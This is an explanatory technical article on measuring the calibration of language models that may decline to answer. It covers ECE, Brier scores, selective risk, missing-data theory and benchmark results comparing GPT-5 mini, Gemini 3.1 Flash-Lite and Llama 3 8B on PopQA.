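# Measuring the calibration of language models that can decline to answer

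## Confidence, calibration and coverage

Calibration is the match between how sure a source claims to be and how often it is right. A weather forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain on many days is well calibrated if rain falls on about 70% of them. To test a language model in the same way, researchers ask it questions with known answers, have it attach a probability to each answer, and compare those probabilities with how often the answers are right. Readers often cannot check an answer, but a trustworthy probability would at least show them which answers need checking.

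Many tests also let the model reply "I don't know", which complicates the measurement. These replies can't be marked right or wrong, so researchers often compute calibration only on the questions the model chose to answer. Interpreting that score requires some definitions from the literatures on calibration and on selective prediction, which is prediction with the option to decline.

### Stated confidence and calibration

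Stated confidence is the probability a model gives that its own answer is correct. Researchers usually get it by asking the model. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) added a request for a whole number from 0 to 100 to each of 200 multiple-choice questions. The prompt explained that 50 means a coin flip and 25 a random guess among the four options. Models can also state confidence in words. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) had models choose among ten phrases from "No chance" to "Almost certain", each covering a ten-point range. Other methods derive a probability on the same scale from the model's internal scores for candidate words, without the model stating it.

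Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the definition of calibration simply: of 100 predictions made with a confidence of 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Perfect calibration requires the same match at every level of confidence *p*:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p$$

No finite test can check calibration exactly, because confidence can take any value and few answers may share the same one. Researchers therefore sort answers into bins, such as 80% to 90% confidence, and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. This is easier with language models because they round the confidence they state. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested eleven models in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*. On one of their tests, the non-reasoning chat models stated a multiple of 5% in 91.4% of replies.

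A reliability diagram plots each bin's average confidence on the horizontal axis and its accuracy on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) prefers such curves to single scores because they show where in the confidence range a model is miscalibrated. Guo and colleagues point out that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, so a point far from the diagonal may represent a few answers or thousands.

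### Scoring the match

Expected calibration error (ECE) repairs that by weighting each bin by its size. With *n* answers in *M* bins, and *n*ₘ answers in bin *m*,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

For example, a model might answer 20 questions, stating 90% confidence on ten and 60% on the other ten. It gets eight of the first ten right and six of the second. The 90% bin has an accuracy of 0.8, which is 0.1 below its confidence. This bin holds half the answers, so it contributes 0.05 to the expected calibration error (ECE). The 60% bin's accuracy matches its confidence, so it contributes nothing. The ECE is 0.05, or 5 percentage points.

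ECE takes absolute differences, so it doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The calibration gap, which is average stated confidence minus accuracy, does. Here it is 75% minus 70%, or +5 points, so the model is overconfident. The two figures agree here because only one bin is off. If the model had got seven right at 60%, one bin would be 10 points overconfident and the other 10 points underconfident, giving an ECE of 10 points and a calibration gap of zero. ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the bins, as ffrench-Constant and colleagues note about their own ten equal bins.

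The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the stated confidence *c* of each answer and its outcome *z*, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - z_i)^2$$

A lower Brier score is better. In the example, a right answer at 90% confidence adds 0.01 to the total and a wrong one adds 0.81, while at 60% they add 0.16 and 0.36. The total for the 20 answers is 4.1, which gives a score of 0.205. That score is hard to interpret without a reference point. A model that guesses at random among four options and always states 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.1875, which is better than the example model's, though the guesser is right a quarter of the time and the example model 70% of the time. The Brier score depends on the difficulty of the questions as well as on calibration.

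The Brier score also depends on discrimination, which is how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. A model can be calibrated without discriminating at all. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives the standard case, a model that attaches its overall accuracy to every answer. If the model in the example stated 70% on all 20 answers, its ECE would fall from 5 points to zero. Its Brier score would rise slightly, to 0.21, because its confidence would no longer separate the answers that are right eight times in ten from those that are right six times in ten. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly drawn right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counting half. This would drop from 0.62 to 0.50, which is no better than random ranking. So a lower Brier score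 does not by itself demonstrate better calibration, as Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) caution about their own use of the score in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*.

### Coverage and selective risk

Abstention is declining to answer and, unless a different reason is given, declining because the model does not know enough. Two figures describe a model that abstains. If a test has *N* questions, and the model answers *C* of them correctly and *E* wrongly, then in the notation of Terven and colleagues

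$$\text{coverage} = \frac{C+E}{N}, \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{E}{C+E}$$

Coverage is the share of questions that the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those answers. A model that answers 60 questions out of 100 and gets 48 right has a coverage of 60% and a selective risk of 20%. If it declines every question, its selective risk and any calibration score are undefined, since there are no answers to score.

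Neither selective risk nor coverage means much alone. A model that answers one question in a thousand and gets it right has a selective risk of zero. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) criticizes papers that report accuracy only over the answered questions, because they omit how much coverage was given up to reach that accuracy. Selective risk also does not reflect the model's confidence. If a model gets 48 of 60 answers right, its selective risk is 20% whether it stated 80% or 99% confidence on every answer, but its calibration gap is zero in the first case and 19 points in the second.

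### Four kinds of "no answer"

Somebody has to decide which replies count as declined, and quite different things end up in that pile.

The theory applies to a plain "I don't know", but the reason for that answer still matters. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) separates abstention caused by the question (it is ambiguous, or nobody could know the answer) from abstention caused by gaps in the model's knowledge. *I-CALM* (2026) makes a similar distinction and notes that much of the literature studies questions where withholding an answer is the correct response. Measuring calibration instead requires questions with a checkable answer that the model may or may not know.

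A policy refusal follows from a rule about what the model is allowed to produce, so the model may well know the answer. One category in *ConfidenceBench* asks for exact words from well-known books, such as the fifth word of a chapter in a Harry Potter novel. That category produced most of the refusals in the study, and most of the refusals within it concerned copyright. Counting these as admissions of ignorance would confuse copyright restrictions with a lack of knowledge. Researchers who study refusals themselves sort them by reason, and *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) separates policy-based from ethics-based ones. It also judges a reply by whether it carries out the request, since a model may announce a refusal and then answer anyway.

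A hedged answer such as "Most likely red" is still an answer, because it names a colour that a grader can check and expresses some confidence in words. Counting it as an abstention removes a low-confidence answer from the set on which confidence is scored. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (2025) grades that exact phrase as an answer, while *AbstentionBench* (2025) instructs its automatic judge to count expressions of high uncertainty as abstention. Some replies are borderline, such as "I can't answer the question, but I suppose the answer might be...", which Wen and colleagues call partial abstention.

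An unparseable output (an empty reply, a text cut off halfway, a format that the grading program cannot read) reveals almost nothing about what the model knows, but the evaluation still has to classify it. Terven and colleagues count empty and truncated replies as errors when the model answers directly. Suppose that five of the 40 unanswered questions in the example above were truncated replies. Counting them as errors gives a coverage of 65% and a selective risk of 26%, while counting them as declined gives 60% and 20%.

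### Two signals from one model

A model that can decline to answer signals how much it knows through its stated confidence and its decision whether to answer. The decision carries information of its own. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026), models first answered multiple-choice questions, then were given a version that allowed them to abstain. On questions drawn from SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, GPT-4o abstained on 65% of the questions it had got right and 85% of those it had got wrong. All four models in the study abstained more often on questions they had got wrong, though for some the difference was slight.

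It is unclear how closely the two signals agree. Kumaran and colleagues found that confidence measured beforehand, with no option to abstain, predicted which questions a model would later decline, as if the model compared its confidence with a threshold. When they artificially raised one model's internal confidence signal, it abstained less often, and when they lowered the signal, it abstained more often. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found a much looser connection. They told models that the penalty for a wrong answer would be up to 100 times the reward for a right one, but the models still answered nearly everything, including questions their stated confidence implied they should decline. That stated confidence was poorly calibrated on the hardest test, with an ECE of 47 points or more for every model. Even so, a simple rule that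 decided when to answer from the models' stated confidence would have lost far fewer points than the models' own decisions did.

A calibration score uses the model's stated confidence but not its decision to answer or decline. Two models could each answer 50 questions out of 100, state 80% confidence every time and get 40 right. One might have declined 50 questions it would have got wrong, and the other 50 it would have got right. Both would have an ECE of zero and the same Brier score, coverage and selective risk, although only the first is good at choosing when to decline.

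### Which questions the score describes

A calibration score depends on the questions used to measure it, even for models that never decline to answer. Across all their tests, Michael and colleagues found an average stated confidence of 88% against an accuracy of 79%. In one of the tests, LifeEval, researchers can adjust the difficulty. The model is given a person's sex and an age they have already reached, guesses the age at which they will die, and states the probability that the guess falls within a certain number of years of the truth. Actuarial tables supply the real probability. On the narrowest margin, the models stated 34.2% on average and the real figure was 9.6%, so they were overconfident by about 25 points. With a margin of 20 years, they stated 80.5% and the real figure was 92.0%, so they were underconfident by 11.5 points. Stated confidence rose as the margin widened, but by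 less than accuracy did.

Data cleaning also changes the set of questions. Michael and colleagues dropped replies they could not parse, and 54 replies that hedged with phrases like "maybe", because they had not decided in advance how to score them. They then kept only the questions that every model had answered successfully. This left 86 of the 230 logic questions from the American law school admission test, and the calibration figures for that test cover only those 86. The procedure is defensible, and they describe it in full.

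When a model can decline, the model does this trimming itself. It divides the full question set, meaning every question on the test, into the answered subset and the rest. Two claims that sound alike then come apart:

- The model is right 80% of the time when it says 80%.
- The model is right 80% of the time when it says 80% and chose to answer.

The condition in the longer claim goes by the name of selective calibration, a term from Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*. Written out for every level of confidence, it is

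$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{answered}) = p$$

A model's stated confidence can be accurate for the questions it chooses to answer but not for all questions, or the reverse. Suppose a model made to answer 100 questions would state 80% confidence on each and get 70 right. Allowed to decline, it answers 50 and gets 40 right. The 80% is then accurate for the answers a user sees but 10 points too high over all 100 questions, because the model would have got only 30 of the 50 declined questions right. Now suppose it would get 80 of the 100 right, including 45 of the 50 it chooses to answer. The 80% is then accurate over all 100 questions but 10 points too low for the answers a user sees.

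The claims coincide at every confidence level where the model answers if the decision to answer depends only on the stated number. For example, if the model answers whenever that number is at least 70%, knowing that it answered adds no information to a stated 80%. The claims can differ when the decision also depends on something the number leaves out. Kumaran and colleagues give some reason to expect this. They decoded the internal activity of models just before the answer and concluded that stated confidence captures only part of a richer internal signal. Their questions were all multiple-choice, so it is uncertain how far this applies to free-form answers.

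Selective calibration, which is calibration on the questions a model chose to answer, is what matters to people who will see only those answers. Calibration on all questions matters to anyone who wants to know how well the model judges its own knowledge, or who plans to use it where it isn't allowed to decline. Testing this requires an answer and a stated confidence for the declined questions too, so a transcript that records only "I don't know" for them is not enough.

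## How declining questions changes a calibration score

When a model declines a question, that question drops out of its calibration score. The score for the remaining answers may rise, fall or stay the same, depending on which questions the model declines at each level of confidence. An evaluator who has an answer and a stated confidence for every question, including the declined ones, can see this effect by comparing the answered subset with the full question set.

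Kumaran and colleagues found that models substantially recompute the probabilities they give to candidate answers when a prompt offers the option to abstain. The confidence a model states on a forced answer may therefore not be the basis for its decision to decline. The arithmetic below ignores this and assumes a single confidence for each question.

### Accuracy at one level of confidence

Take all the questions on which the model states, or would state, a confidence of *c*, and let *r*(*c*) be the share of them that it answers. Its accuracy over all these questions is the average of its accuracy on the answered and the declined ones, weighted by the share of each:

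$$\text{acc}_{\text{full}}(c) = r(c)\,\text{acc}_{\text{ans}}(c) + \bigl(1-r(c)\bigr)\,\text{acc}_{\text{dec}}(c)$$

Consider again the model that would state 80% on each of 100 questions and get 70 right. It answers half of them with an accuracy of 80%, and it would get 60% of the other half right, which averages to 70%. Rearranging the formula gives the difference between what the answered subset shows and what the full set would show:

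$$\text{acc}_{\text{ans}}(c) - \text{acc}_{\text{full}}(c) = \bigl(1-r(c)\bigr)\bigl(\text{acc}_{\text{ans}}(c) - \text{acc}_{\text{dec}}(c)\bigr)$$

Here, accuracy on the answered questions differs from accuracy on all questions at that confidence level by half of 20 points, or 10 points. The two are equal only if the model answers every question at that level, or if it would be right equally often on the questions it answers and the ones it declines. This condition applies to each level separately, so a model could meet it at 90% confidence and fail it at 60%.

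Declining also changes how many answers there are at each level. ECE weights each level by its number of answers, so it can change even when accuracy at every level stays the same. If each stated number has its own bin, the change in ECE splits into two sums. Write *g*(*c*) for the absolute difference between accuracy and confidence at level *c*, and *w*(*c*) for the share of answers at that level:

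$$\text{ECE}_{\text{ans}} - \text{ECE}_{\text{full}} = \sum_c w_{\text{ans}}(c)\bigl[g_{\text{ans}}(c) - g_{\text{full}}(c)\bigr] + \sum_c \bigl[w_{\text{ans}}(c) - w_{\text{full}}(c)\bigr]\,g_{\text{full}}(c)$$

The left sum covers changes in accuracy within levels, and the right sum covers changes in weight between levels. Either can be zero while the other is large.

### Declining below a threshold

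The simplest rule is to decline every question on which the model's stated confidence falls below a threshold. This can't change accuracy at the remaining confidence levels, so a model that was calibrated at every level stays calibrated at those levels, however high the threshold.

For any other model, the change in bin weights can raise or lower the ECE. Suppose a model states 95% on 100 questions and gets 75 right, and states 50% on another 100 and gets 50 right. If it then declines every question on which it would state 50%, its ECE rises from 0.10 to 0.20.

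| | All 200 questions | The 100 answered at 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 62.5% | 75% |
| Average stated confidence | 72.5% | 95% |
| Calibration gap | +10 points | +20 points |
| ECE | 10 points | 20 points |
| Brier score | 0.239 | 0.228 |
| Discrimination | 0.63 | 0.50 |

Accuracy rises by 12.5 points while the ECE doubles. The model was always 20 points overconfident at 95%, but before it declined any questions, its calibrated answers at 50% halved the average calibration error. The Brier score still improves slightly, because an answer at 50% confidence scores 0.25 whether it is right or wrong, which is worse than the average score for answers at 95% here. Discrimination falls to chance because the remaining answers all have the same confidence.

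With a threshold, the full-set ECE is the average of the ECE on the answered questions and the ECE on the declined ones, weighted by the share of questions in each group. In the example, that is half of 20 points plus half of zero, or 10 points. Declining therefore raises the ECE whenever the declined answers were better calibrated than the ones the model kept. If the miscalibration had been among the low-confidence answers, with 95 right at 95% confidence and only 30 right at 50%, the same threshold would have cut the ECE from 10 points to zero.

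The example above shows that answering only where confidence is high does not always make a model look better calibrated, contrary to a common intuition and to Ravikumar's (2026) argument in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*. Fisch and colleagues more carefully say that more confident predictions are often, but not always, better calibrated.

A threshold can be gradual. If a model answers a random 90% of the questions at one confidence level and a random 30% at another, accuracy within each level stays the same apart from sampling noise. Kumaran and colleagues fitted a rule of this kind to their models, in which the probability of abstaining rises smoothly as confidence falls past a cutoff and a second parameter sets the steepness.

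When a bin covers a range of confidences, the threshold for declining can fall inside it and change its calibration gap. Suppose the bin from 80% to 90% holds 50 answers at 82% confidence, of which 44 are right, and 50 at 88%, of which 41 are right. Average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. If the model declines everything below 85%, only the answers at 88% remain, and their accuracy is 82%. The bin now has a gap of 6 points, which the answers at 82% had cancelled because their accuracy was 6 points above their confidence.

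Changing the confidence threshold below which a model declines can also change its score, even when its underlying predictions stay the same. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas, 2023) compared two copies of one image classifier, one that declined below a confidence of 0.8 and one that declined below 0.5. The stricter copy's answer rate was 20 percentage points lower, and it scored 0.06 better on a version of the Brier score, although both copies would have made the same predictions if they had answered every image.

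### Declining on information that stated confidence leaves out

A model may also decline for reasons that its stated confidence does not reflect. For example, model A states 90% confidence on all 100 questions of a test. It gets 57 of the 60 easy questions right and 10 of the 40 hard ones. Its accuracy is 67%, so it is overconfident by 23 points.

Now model A may decline to answer. It declines 36 of the hard questions, 9 of which it would have got right. It answers 64 questions and gets 58 right, an accuracy of 90.6%. The calibration gap is now −0.6 points, which is close to perfect, although the model's confidence on each question has not changed. The next table varies how many hard questions it declines, assuming it would always have got a quarter of them right.

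| Hard questions declined | Questions answered | Right answers | Accuracy | Calibration gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 67 | 67.0% | +23.0 points |
| 20 | 80 | 62 | 77.5% | +12.5 points |
| 28 | 72 | 60 | 83.3% | +6.7 points |
| 36 | 64 | 58 | 90.6% | −0.6 points |
| 40 | 60 | 57 | 95.0% | −5.0 points |

The ECE is smallest at 36 declined questions only because the remaining mix of easy and hard questions happens to have an accuracy near 90%. Declining the last four hard questions makes the answers more accurate but worsens the ECE.

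The near-zero gap is accurate for the 64 answers. But in a product that did not let it decline, the same model would report 90% confidence on hard questions that it gets right a quarter of the time.

Model A can do this because answers with the same stated confidence have very different chances of being right. Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux (2022), in *Beyond calibration*, studied this situation in classifiers. In their example, a calibrated cancer test assigns a 60% risk to a group of patients, but everyone in one subgroup has cancer and only 20% of the other subgroup does. The 60% figure is correct for the group as a whole but for neither subgroup. They call the resulting penalty the grouping loss, and they found it in pre-trained image and language networks, notably when the test data differed from the training data.

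The Brier score is the sum of a calibration loss, a grouping loss and an irreducible loss. The grouping loss is the variance of the true chance of being right among answers with the same stated confidence. The irreducible loss would remain even if every stated probability equaled the true chance of being right. If model A's true chance of being right is 95% on each easy question and 25% on each hard one, its score breaks down as follows.

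| | All 100 questions | The 64 answered |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration loss | 0.0529 | 0.0000 |
| Grouping loss | 0.1176 | 0.0287 |
| Irreducible loss | 0.1035 | 0.0563 |
| Brier score | 0.2740 | 0.0850 |

All three parts shrink when the model declines questions, even though its confidence has not improved. If it instead answered all 100 questions and stated 95% confidence on the easy ones and 25% on the hard ones, its calibration loss and grouping loss would both be zero and its Brier score would be 0.1035.

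The grouping loss also limits how far abstention can move the accuracy at a given confidence, provided the model decides without access to the correct answer. If it answers a share *r* of the questions at that level, accuracy can shift by at most

$$\sqrt{\text{grouping loss} \times \frac{1-r}{r}}$$

For model A that is 25.7 points, and the actual shift was 23.6. If the grouping loss at a level is zero, the model is equally likely to answer every question there correctly, so no way of choosing among them makes a systematic difference.

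Abstention can also worsen a good calibration score. Suppose a calibrated model states 70% confidence on 100 questions and gets 70 right. When allowed to decline, it skips 20 questions it would have got wrong and 10 it would have got right. This is skilful, since it avoids two thirds of its errors and gives up only a seventh of its right answers. It now gets 60 of 70 right, or 85.7%, while still stating 70%, so it looks underconfident and its ECE rises from zero to 15.7 points. Its Brier score, however, improves from 0.21 to 0.147.

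In both examples the model declines its wrong answers more readily than its right ones, which raises accuracy at the stated confidence and lowers the calibration gap. An overconfident model will therefore look better calibrated, unless the shift overshoots. A calibrated model will look underconfident, and an underconfident one more so. The language models that Michael and colleagues tested were overconfident on average, so skilful abstention will probably make such models look better calibrated more often than worse. The effect varied in *I-CALM*, where ECE was higher on the answered subset than on all questions for GPT-5 mini (14.7 points against 10.4) but lower for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (30.8 against 33.2).

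Fisch and colleagues deliberately used declining to reduce calibration error. In their simplest illustration, a classifier's confidence is exactly right for inputs that have a certain feature and too low by a fixed amount for inputs that lack it. Answering only the inputs with the feature brings the calibration error to zero without changing the classifier. They also prove that for any fixed classifier and any minimum coverage, there is a way to decline some inputs without raising the calibration error. When they trained a small separate network to choose which images and lung scans a classifier should answer, it reduced calibration error by 18% to 25% compared with standard rules for declining. Some of those standard rules, such as rejecting inputs that look unusual, could make calibration worse.

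A separate selector can lower a classifier's calibration error without improving its confidence estimates, so comparing two models' calibration errors may not show which one judges its own knowledge better.

Comparing models at matched coverage, as Ravikumar recommends, solves only part of the problem, because it fixes how many questions each model declines but not which ones. Coverage does vary widely. In the SimpleQA results he reanalyses, the share of questions that models did not attempt ranges from 0.9% to 75.3%. But a copy of model A that also answered 64 questions, chosen at random, would have the same coverage, answers and stated confidence as model A, and its expected calibration gap would be 23 points.

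### What language models appear to do

If language models declined strictly by a threshold on their stated confidence, declining would affect the calibration score only through the weights between levels. Kumaran and colleagues found threshold-like behaviour in their models, but also signs of a second, partly independent signal that evaluates the answer and contributes to the decision to decline. If stated confidence does not fully reflect that signal, a model can decline questions the way model A does.

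Wang and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling models to use their stated confidence to decide whether to answer or abstain, so as to avoid the penalty for a wrong answer. This barely changed how often the models abstained or how well their decisions agreed with their confidence. Evaluators therefore can't assume that a model follows a confidence rule in its prompt.

*I-CALM* compared models' own decisions to decline with a cutoff on stated confidence, at the same coverage. It measured how much more likely each method was to withhold a wrong answer than a right one. Under the study's full prompt, the models' own decisions did better for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite (38 points against 33) and Llama 3 8B (49 against 28), while the cutoff did slightly better for GPT-5 mini (48 against 44). Where a model's own decisions did better, they seem to draw on information that its stated confidence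 leaves out. However, the comparison is imperfect because the two methods had different calibration errors even over all questions, so the cutoff was not applied to the same answers and confidences that the models produced under the full prompt.

Overall abstention rates can't show whether a model uses its stated confidence to decide when to abstain, either. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, GPT-4o abstained on 79% of the questions it had got wrong and 61% of those it had got right on MMLU-Pro, a harder multiple-choice test, repeating the pattern it showed on SimpleQA. A model that abstained whenever its stated confidence fell below a threshold would produce such a difference, since low-confidence answers are wrong more often. A model that ignored its stated confidence and recognised hard questions in some other way could produce it too. To tell these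 apart, an evaluator has to compare abstention rates for right and wrong answers at the same stated confidence.

### Declined answers as missing data

Statisticians faced this problem long before language models, in surveys where some people skip a question and in trials where some patients drop out. Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, asked when an analyst may ignore the process that caused the gaps and use only the remaining data. His central condition is that the data are "missing at random", meaning that, given the observed values, the probability of the observed pattern of gaps does not depend on the missing values. This is weaker than requiring the gaps to be completely random, because they can still depend on the observed values.

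Seaman, Galati and colleagues (2013) found in *What Is Meant by “Missing at Random”?* that later authors used the term loosely. Some required the condition only for the pattern of gaps that actually occurred, as Rubin had, while others required it for every pattern that could have occurred. The paper also distinguishes this condition from the stricter one that data are missing *completely* at random, where the chance of a gap does not depend on any of the data, observed or missing.

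When a model declines a question in a calibration test, the test doesn't show whether it would have answered correctly. Choe and colleagues, who applied Rubin's missing-data framework to models that abstain, conclude that a score on the answered questions represents the full set only if these results are missing completely at random, which in effect means that the model declines questions at random. They call this condition unrealistic.

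If the evaluator records a confidence for every question, a threshold on stated confidence satisfies the weaker condition, because whether a question goes unanswered depends only on that recorded confidence. The evaluator can therefore estimate accuracy correctly at each remaining confidence level. But the model gives no answers below the threshold, so the evaluator can't estimate accuracy there. Choe and colleagues have a separate requirement, called positivity, that every question must have some chance of getting an answer, and a threshold fails it.

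If the evaluator records only stated confidence, Model A's missing answers are not missing at random, because its confidence is the same on every question and the ones it declines are mostly ones it would get wrong. They become missing at random once the evaluator also records which questions are hard, because Model A is no more likely to be wrong on the hard questions it declines than on the hard questions it answers. The evaluator can then estimate full-set accuracy from the answered questions alone. Model A got 57 of 60 easy questions right (95%) and 1 of the 4 hard questions it answered (25%). Weighting these rates by the 60 easy and 40 hard questions on the test gives 67%, the true full-set accuracy.

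However, the 25% comes from only four answers, so its standard error is about 22 points, which gives the 67% a standard error of about 9 points. If the model had declined all forty hard questions, there would have been no hard-question answers to weight.

Choe and colleagues generalise this by conditioning on the whole question rather than on a label such as "hard". They prove that the missing scores are always missing at random in this sense if the test questions are independent of the training data. A model decides whether to abstain without access to the correct answer, so its decision can depend only on the question and chance. In one of their simulations, two classifiers had accuracies of 86% and 81% on the questions they answered, but 86% and 74% over all questions. Their preferred estimator models both the chance of abstaining and the accuracy on answered questions. With flexible machine-learning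 models for both, its 95% intervals for the difference between the two classifiers missed the true value in about 5% of runs, as they should. Intervals from predicting the missing scores using only the answered questions missed it in 64% of runs or more.

The proof's assumptions may not hold for language models. If the benchmark is public, the test questions may have been in the training data. The proof also assumes that the question determines the model's prediction, but a model that samples its answers may draft one and decline because its confidence is low, then draft a different answer on another run and give it. Its decision then depends on the draft as well as the question, and the evaluator never sees the drafts behind the declined questions. Positivity is also doubtful, because a model may decline some questions every time, and its accuracy on those could be anything.

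### The answered subset as a subgroup

Research on fairness has raised the same issue. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) considers a lender that predicts whether people will repay a loan. The lender could give every member of a disadvantaged group the same low probability, equal to the group's average repayment rate. Its predictions would be perfectly calibrated for the group, but it would still turn away members who were very likely to repay. The calibrated model that states 70% on every question has the same defect, because 70% is accurate for the 100 questions as a group but not for the 70 it chooses to answer.

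Their remedy, multicalibration, requires predictions to be calibrated within every subgroup in a large collection, and the subgroups may overlap. If the answered questions are one of those subgroups, the stated confidence is by definition calibrated on them, up to the error the requirement allows.

No predictor can be calibrated on every conceivable subgroup. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give the example of a forecaster who predicts an 80% chance of rain in a city on each of ten days, and it rains on eight of them. The forecast was too high for the two dry days, but nobody could have picked those days out in advance. They therefore require calibration only on large subgroups that a reasonably simple rule can identify beforehand, since small groups have too little data to learn from.

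A model chooses which questions to decline before anyone marks its answers, using whatever information is available to it, whereas the questions it gets wrong can be identified only by marking. So if, at the same stated confidence, the model is right more often on the questions it answers than on those it declines, it had information that its stated confidence should have reflected.

Adjusting the stated confidence can also restore that information. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that making an existing predictor multicalibrated need not reduce its accuracy, measured by squared distance from the true probabilities. For example, the model that states 70% on all 100 questions answers 70 of them, getting 60 right, and declines 30, of which it would have got 10 right. An evaluator who has the model's forced answers could replace the 70% with 86% on the questions it answers and 33% on those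 it declines. The confidence would still be calibrated over all 100 questions, and the Brier score would fall from 0.21 to 0.15.

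## What the model would have said on declined questions

Correcting the stated confidence in the last example required a forced answer to each of the 30 questions the model declined. An evaluator can get these answers by asking the model for its best guess after it declines. Without guesses, an evaluator can instead calculate the best and worst results that the declined questions could have produced.

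### Free and forced answers in memory research

Psychologists developed this comparison in studies of people. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, had 71 students at the University of Haifa take a 60-question general-knowledge test twice. Some students wrote their own answers and others chose among five options. On the first pass they had to answer every question, guessing if necessary, and state the probability that each answer was right. On the second pass they could skip questions, earning one shekel for each right answer and losing one shekel, or ten in a high-penalty group, for each wrong one.

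Students who wrote their own answers got 46.7% right when they had to answer every question. When they could skip questions, 76.4% of their answers were right under the small penalty and 88.1% under the large one, but they answered only about 38% of all the questions correctly. Koriat and Goldsmith call the share of given answers that are right "accuracy" and the share of all questions answered correctly "quantity". The two are equal when people must answer everything and differ once they can skip.

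On the forced pass, the students' average confidence was 89% for answers they later gave and 29% for answers they later withheld. A single confidence cutoff for each student reproduced 92% of the decisions to give or withhold an answer. This fits the paper's model, in which a person finds their best candidate answer, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it if that probability passes a threshold.

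A second experiment, with 30 students, included questions that have a tempting wrong answer, such as "What is the capital of Australia?", which many people confidently answer with "Sydney". On these questions, the students' average confidence was 32%, and they got 12% right. Their confidence was a poor guide to which answers were right, but they still relied on it when deciding which answers to give. The answers they gave had an average confidence of 67%, compared with 15% for those they withheld.

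A forced answer is a useful stand-in only if it resembles what the person would otherwise have said. In the first experiment, only 1.1% of answers differed between the forced and free tests. Fewer than 0.8% differed in the second, where some students took the free test first and the order made little or no difference. However, the students took the same test twice in quick succession and may have remembered their earlier answers. The comparison also covers only the questions that students chose to answer, because a skipped question has no free answer to compare with the forced one.

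### A forced guess after "I don't know"

*I-CALM* makes this comparison for language models, with the forced answer coming after the model declines. Its main experiment used PopQA, a set of 14,267 short factual questions that emphasizes obscure facts. Under the prompt's scoring rule, a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and "I don't know" earns 0.4. The prompt also lists five principles, about truthfulness, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity, and asks for a confidence between 0 and 1 with each answer. If the model replies "I don't know", it must then give its best guess and its confidence in that guess.

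Every question therefore has one answer and one confidence, taken from the direct answer if the model gave one and from the forced guess if it declined. The study describes this as two stages, but the model writes both in a single reply.

With an answer to every question, an evaluator can measure how well the model chose what to decline. The error capture rate is the share of all wrong answers that the model withheld, counting its forced guesses. Correct-answer retention is the share of all right answers that it gave directly. Their sum minus one is a score called *J*, which is also the difference between two rates of declining:

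$$J = P(\text{declined} \mid \text{wrong}) - P(\text{declined} \mid \text{right})$$

Model A from the last section declined 27 of the 33 questions it would have got wrong and 9 of the 67 it would have got right, so its error capture rate is 82%, its correct-answer retention is 87%, and its *J* is 0.68. The copy that declined 36 questions at random would have an expected *J* of zero, and a model that declined exactly the questions it would have got wrong would have a *J* of 1.

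*J* does not use stated confidence at all, so a model can choose well and still be badly calibrated.

### Results on PopQA

*I-CALM* compared its full prompt with four alternatives. The first asked for an answer and neither offered nor forbade declining. The second gave the model permission to say "I don't know". The third asked for an answer and a confidence, without payoffs or principles, and kept the most confident answers until coverage matched that of the full prompt. The fourth applied the same kind of cutoff to the probabilities the model assigned to the words of its answer, which were available only for Llama.

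| Model and method | Coverage | Selective risk | Error capture | Correct-answer retention | *J* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5 mini** | | | | | |
| Plain request | 97% | 53.3% | 5.0% | 99.4% | 0.044 |
| Permission to decline | 29.0% | 22.0% | 87.7% | 46.8% | 0.345 |
| Confidence cutoff | 56.4% | 32.3% | 66.0% | 82.2% | 0.482 |
| Full prompt | 56.4% | 35.5% | 63.6% | 80.8% | 0.444 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite** | | | | | |
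| Plain request | 99.9% | 44.4% | 0.1% | 99.9% | 0.000 |
| Permission to decline | 70.4% | 32.5% | 47.0% | 83.6% | 0.306 |
| Confidence cutoff | 70.6% | 33.0% | 47.6% | 85.2% | 0.328 |
| Full prompt | 70.6% | 32.2% | 50.1% | 87.9% | 0.380 |
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | | | |
| Plain request | 96.3% | 68.3% | 5.1% | 99.7% | 0.048 |
| Permission to decline | 0.2% | 12.1% | 100% | 0.6% | 0.006 |
| Confidence cutoff | 44.7% | 57.1% | 63.6% | 63.9% | 0.275 |
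| Word-probability cutoff | 44.7% | 60.5% | 60.1% | 54.7% | 0.148 |
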